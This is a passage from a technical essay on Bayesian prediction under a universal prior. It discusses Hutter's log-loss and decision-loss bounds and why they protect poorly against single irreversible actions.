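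The agent must still learn which partial hypotheses hold, and this requires its early mistakes to be reversible. The guarantee no longer holds if the odd-numbered tosses start landing tails. A hypothesis that places no constraint on a hazard also gives no protection against it, because the worst case then includes the hazard. An agent that plans for this worst case might refuse to act at all.

### The case for relying on the posterior

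The strongest argument for the posterior is that the log-loss bound holds against every hypothesis with positive prior weight, even if none of them is true. So with a universal prior, a computable forecaster can beat Bayesian prediction in total log-loss by at most ln 2 times the length of its program in bits. Hutter uses this to show that the universal prior also predicts well when the truth is not computable, provided some computable forecaster does. A physical constant with infinitely many unpredictable digits would make the harm bound useless but cause little trouble for prediction.

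The bound also applies to decisions. If each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, Hutter shows that the square root of the Bayesian's total expected loss is at most √(2 ln(1/w)) above the square root of the loss of a forecaster who knows the truth. For a truth of a million bits, this difference is about 1,177. If the informed forecaster loses 10 billion in total, the Bayesian loses at most 2.4% more. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* proves that the ratio of the two losses tends to one as the informed forecaster's loss grows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that when the true sequence is deterministic, the error at time t is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of times.

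These results apply to exact Bayesian prediction, and no computer can calculate the universal version. They are most useful when a system makes many predictions, learns the outcomes and can tolerate some mistakes. They offer much less protection against a single irreversible action.

Other methods face the same difficulty even there. After a million 1s, a forecaster who is certain of another 1 is wrong in world B, and one who is certain of a 0 is wrong in world A. The Bayesian gives B the same probability as at the start, and someone with a reason to expect a change can give B a higher probability.
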